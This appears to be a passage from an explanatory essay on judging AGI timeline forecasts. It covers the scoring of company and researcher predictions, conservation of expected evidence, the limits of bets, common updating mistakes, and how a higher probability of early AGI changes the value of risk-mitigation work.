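Companies' own predictions are harder to score. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Sam Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal. It said the system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI itself judged whether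 it had met the goal, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. According to OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

"Plausible" isn't a probability either. If Altman meant 70% and a sceptic would have said 50%, success gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. OpenAI's next target, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. That date is well before the acquaintance's deadline, so the listener could use the target as a second test. The two of them should write down their probabilities now and agree on an outside judge and on how much human help is allowed.

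Noisy measurements can make even a well-worded prediction hard to check. In January, Cotra forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, Planned Obsolescence reported that a new model had scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval is wide enough to include most plausible forecasts. The acquaintance's prediction avoids some of this problem because it specifies the evaluator's central estimate, but the evaluator could still change its method.

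Cotra also scored ten broader forecasts in August. AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but Cotra was sure it was still far from organising a wedding. Overall, Planned Obsolescence estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Cotra didn't think this was a reason to automatically raise the probability of more extreme milestones. The tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

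A forecaster who has written a detailed scenario can instead compare its pace with that of actual events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, Kokotajlo put the speed at about 75%. If events moved at 75% of the speed the acquaintance expects, their 50% would become 38%.

Whether the scenario looks too fast or too slow depends on the measure. In August, it had been too fast on most measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, which made the scenario too slow on that measure. A listener who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore reach either verdict.

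### Expecting to be persuaded later

Some people say something like, "I'm at 14%, but the next model will probably be impressive, and then I'll be at 40%." If "probably" means 60%, they should already be at 24% or higher. Even if they would drop to 0% after a disappointing model, the average of their future estimates is 0.6 × 40%, or 24%.

The rule, which the Alignment Forum explains under the name of conservation of expected evidence, is

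present probability = P(E) × probability after E + P(not E) × probability after not E

where E is the evidence that might arrive. The nearer prediction obeys it. The listener gives a 28% chance that research will reach four times its old speed, and 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% comes back to the 20% they started with.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed a failure of this kind when new models such as GPT-4 came out. People who hadn't worried about AI tried the models, were impressed and became worried. That makes sense for anyone surprised by the models' abilities, but those who had expected AI to get that good should have been worried already.

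*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues, however, that a long, slow change in one direction isn't always a mistake. Suppose a listener at 20% thinks there is a 10% chance each quarter of clear signs that progress has stalled, which would take them down to 2%. Each quarter without such signs should move them up a little, at first to 22%, because 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 2% = 20%. They could rise for years without error, as long as a small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise each quarter.

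### Bets and their limits

To bet, both people have to state terms. They could agree on a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the prediction about research speed comes true. The acquaintance, who gives it a 60% chance, buys the ticket and expects to gain $20. The listener, who gives it a 20% chance, sells the ticket and also expects to gain $20. The money is tied up for about a year.

Bets on AGI itself reveal less. In one such bet, the listener pays the acquaintance $1,000 now and gets back $1,600 at the end of 2029 if there is no AGI. The acquaintance could invest the $1,000 at 5% a year and have about $1,158 by then. Taking the money is therefore attractive to anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then above 1 − 1,158/1,600, or 28%, so accepting the bet doesn't show that the acquaintance puts it at 50%. A repayment of about $2,300 would be needed to test that figure.

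Long bets also compete with better uses of the money. When someone opened a prediction market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky question, one trader thought the price was far too high and bet against it, but complained that the money would be locked up for years. The trader was wrong about the outcome, but prices in such markets can stay wrong because correcting them isn't worth the wait.

Some disagreements can't be turned into a workable bet. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for other predictions they clearly disagreed on, but found none that would be settled, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days". Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would double within four years before any AI catastrophe. But Yudkowsky could win only when the end looked close, so the terms were awkward and his winnings would be nearly useless.

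### Mistakes that show up in the numbers

The listener can check for signs of most of the common mistakes. The figures come from this example and start from 5% unless the table gives a different starting value.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting a colleague from the same team as an independent source | 32% instead of 15% |
| Counting a test result and the forecast based on it separately | 61% instead of 34% |
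| Going past the insider's own figure without extra evidence | 71%, starting from 20%, when the insider says 50% |
| Taking a forecast of automated AI research for one of AGI | A weighted average of 14% instead of 9% |
| Forgetting that the forecast assumes no long pause | 14% instead of 11%, if a long pause has a 20% chance |
| Keeping the same estimate as the deadline approaches | Still 14% at the end of 2027 instead of 9% |
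| Writing the insider off after one year without AGI | A weight of 0% instead of 17% |
| Waiting for evidence one already expects | 14% today, but an average future estimate of 24% |
| Raising the probability because early AGI would matter more | 5% becomes 14% although nobody has learned anything |

### What a move from 5% to 14% changes

A higher probability changes a decision only if the decision's break-even point lies between the old figure and the new one. A precaution that costs $1,000 and would save $10,000 if AGI arrived by the end of 2029 is worth taking when the probability is above 10%, so a listener who moves from 5% to 14% should now take it. But they shouldn't stop saving for retirement, since there is still an 86% chance that 2030 will begin without AGI. A three-year degree that AGI would make worthless keeps 86% of its expected value instead of 95%, and a loss of about a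 tenth would rarely make another option better.

The change can matter more to someone deciding how to help prepare for AGI. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that work aimed at early arrival can be worth more than the probability of early arrival suggests. Only the people working today can help if AGI comes early, whereas if it comes late, many more people will have had time to work on its risks, so one extra person now adds little. We also have a better idea of what would be useful in the near future.

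Cotton-Barratt assumes that extra work on a problem of unknown difficulty becomes less valuable in proportion to the total work it will receive. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is then

(chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (usefulness of early-focused work now ÷ usefulness of late-focused work now) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for these three ratios. Their product implies that work focused on early arrival (within 20 years) is about three times as valuable as work focused on later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. Estimates for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30.

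The first ratio is the odds of early arrival, so the listener's likelihood ratio of 3 also triples the value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work. With the other two estimates borrowed, early-focused work was worth about 0.8 times as much as late-focused work when the probability of early arrival was 5%, and is worth about 2.4 times as much at 14%. The borrowed estimates are old and refer to different periods, so the tripling is more reliable than either figure.

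In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done today attracts more work later. This model replaces the last two ratios with one for how much work each problem has already received, which the researchers put at 3. Late-focused work was then about one and a half times as valuable as early-focused work. For the listener, the move to 14% would raise the value of early-focused work from about 0.16 to 0.49 times that of late-focused work, so late-focused work would still be better. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

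Others reply that people who work on AI risk already concentrate heavily on early dates and should plan for a broad range. One defender of this position gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, which is about as long as a book takes to write, publish and have an effect, so writing one keeps 80% of its expected value. New organisations and research fields also take years to produce results, but can grow enormously. If AGI arrives in 2035, governments, leading companies and technology may have changed, so plans built around today's could be useless.

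A critic of that view answers that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early. That favours early-focused work when two projects are otherwise about equal, but many projects differ in value. A listener at 14% for the end of 2029 might put the chance of AGI within ten years at roughly 30%. If a project loses its value when AGI arrives before it is finished, a ten-year project that is twice as good as a three-year one has an expected value of 1.4 (70% of 2), compared with 0.86 (86% of 1) for the shorter project, and is still the better choice.
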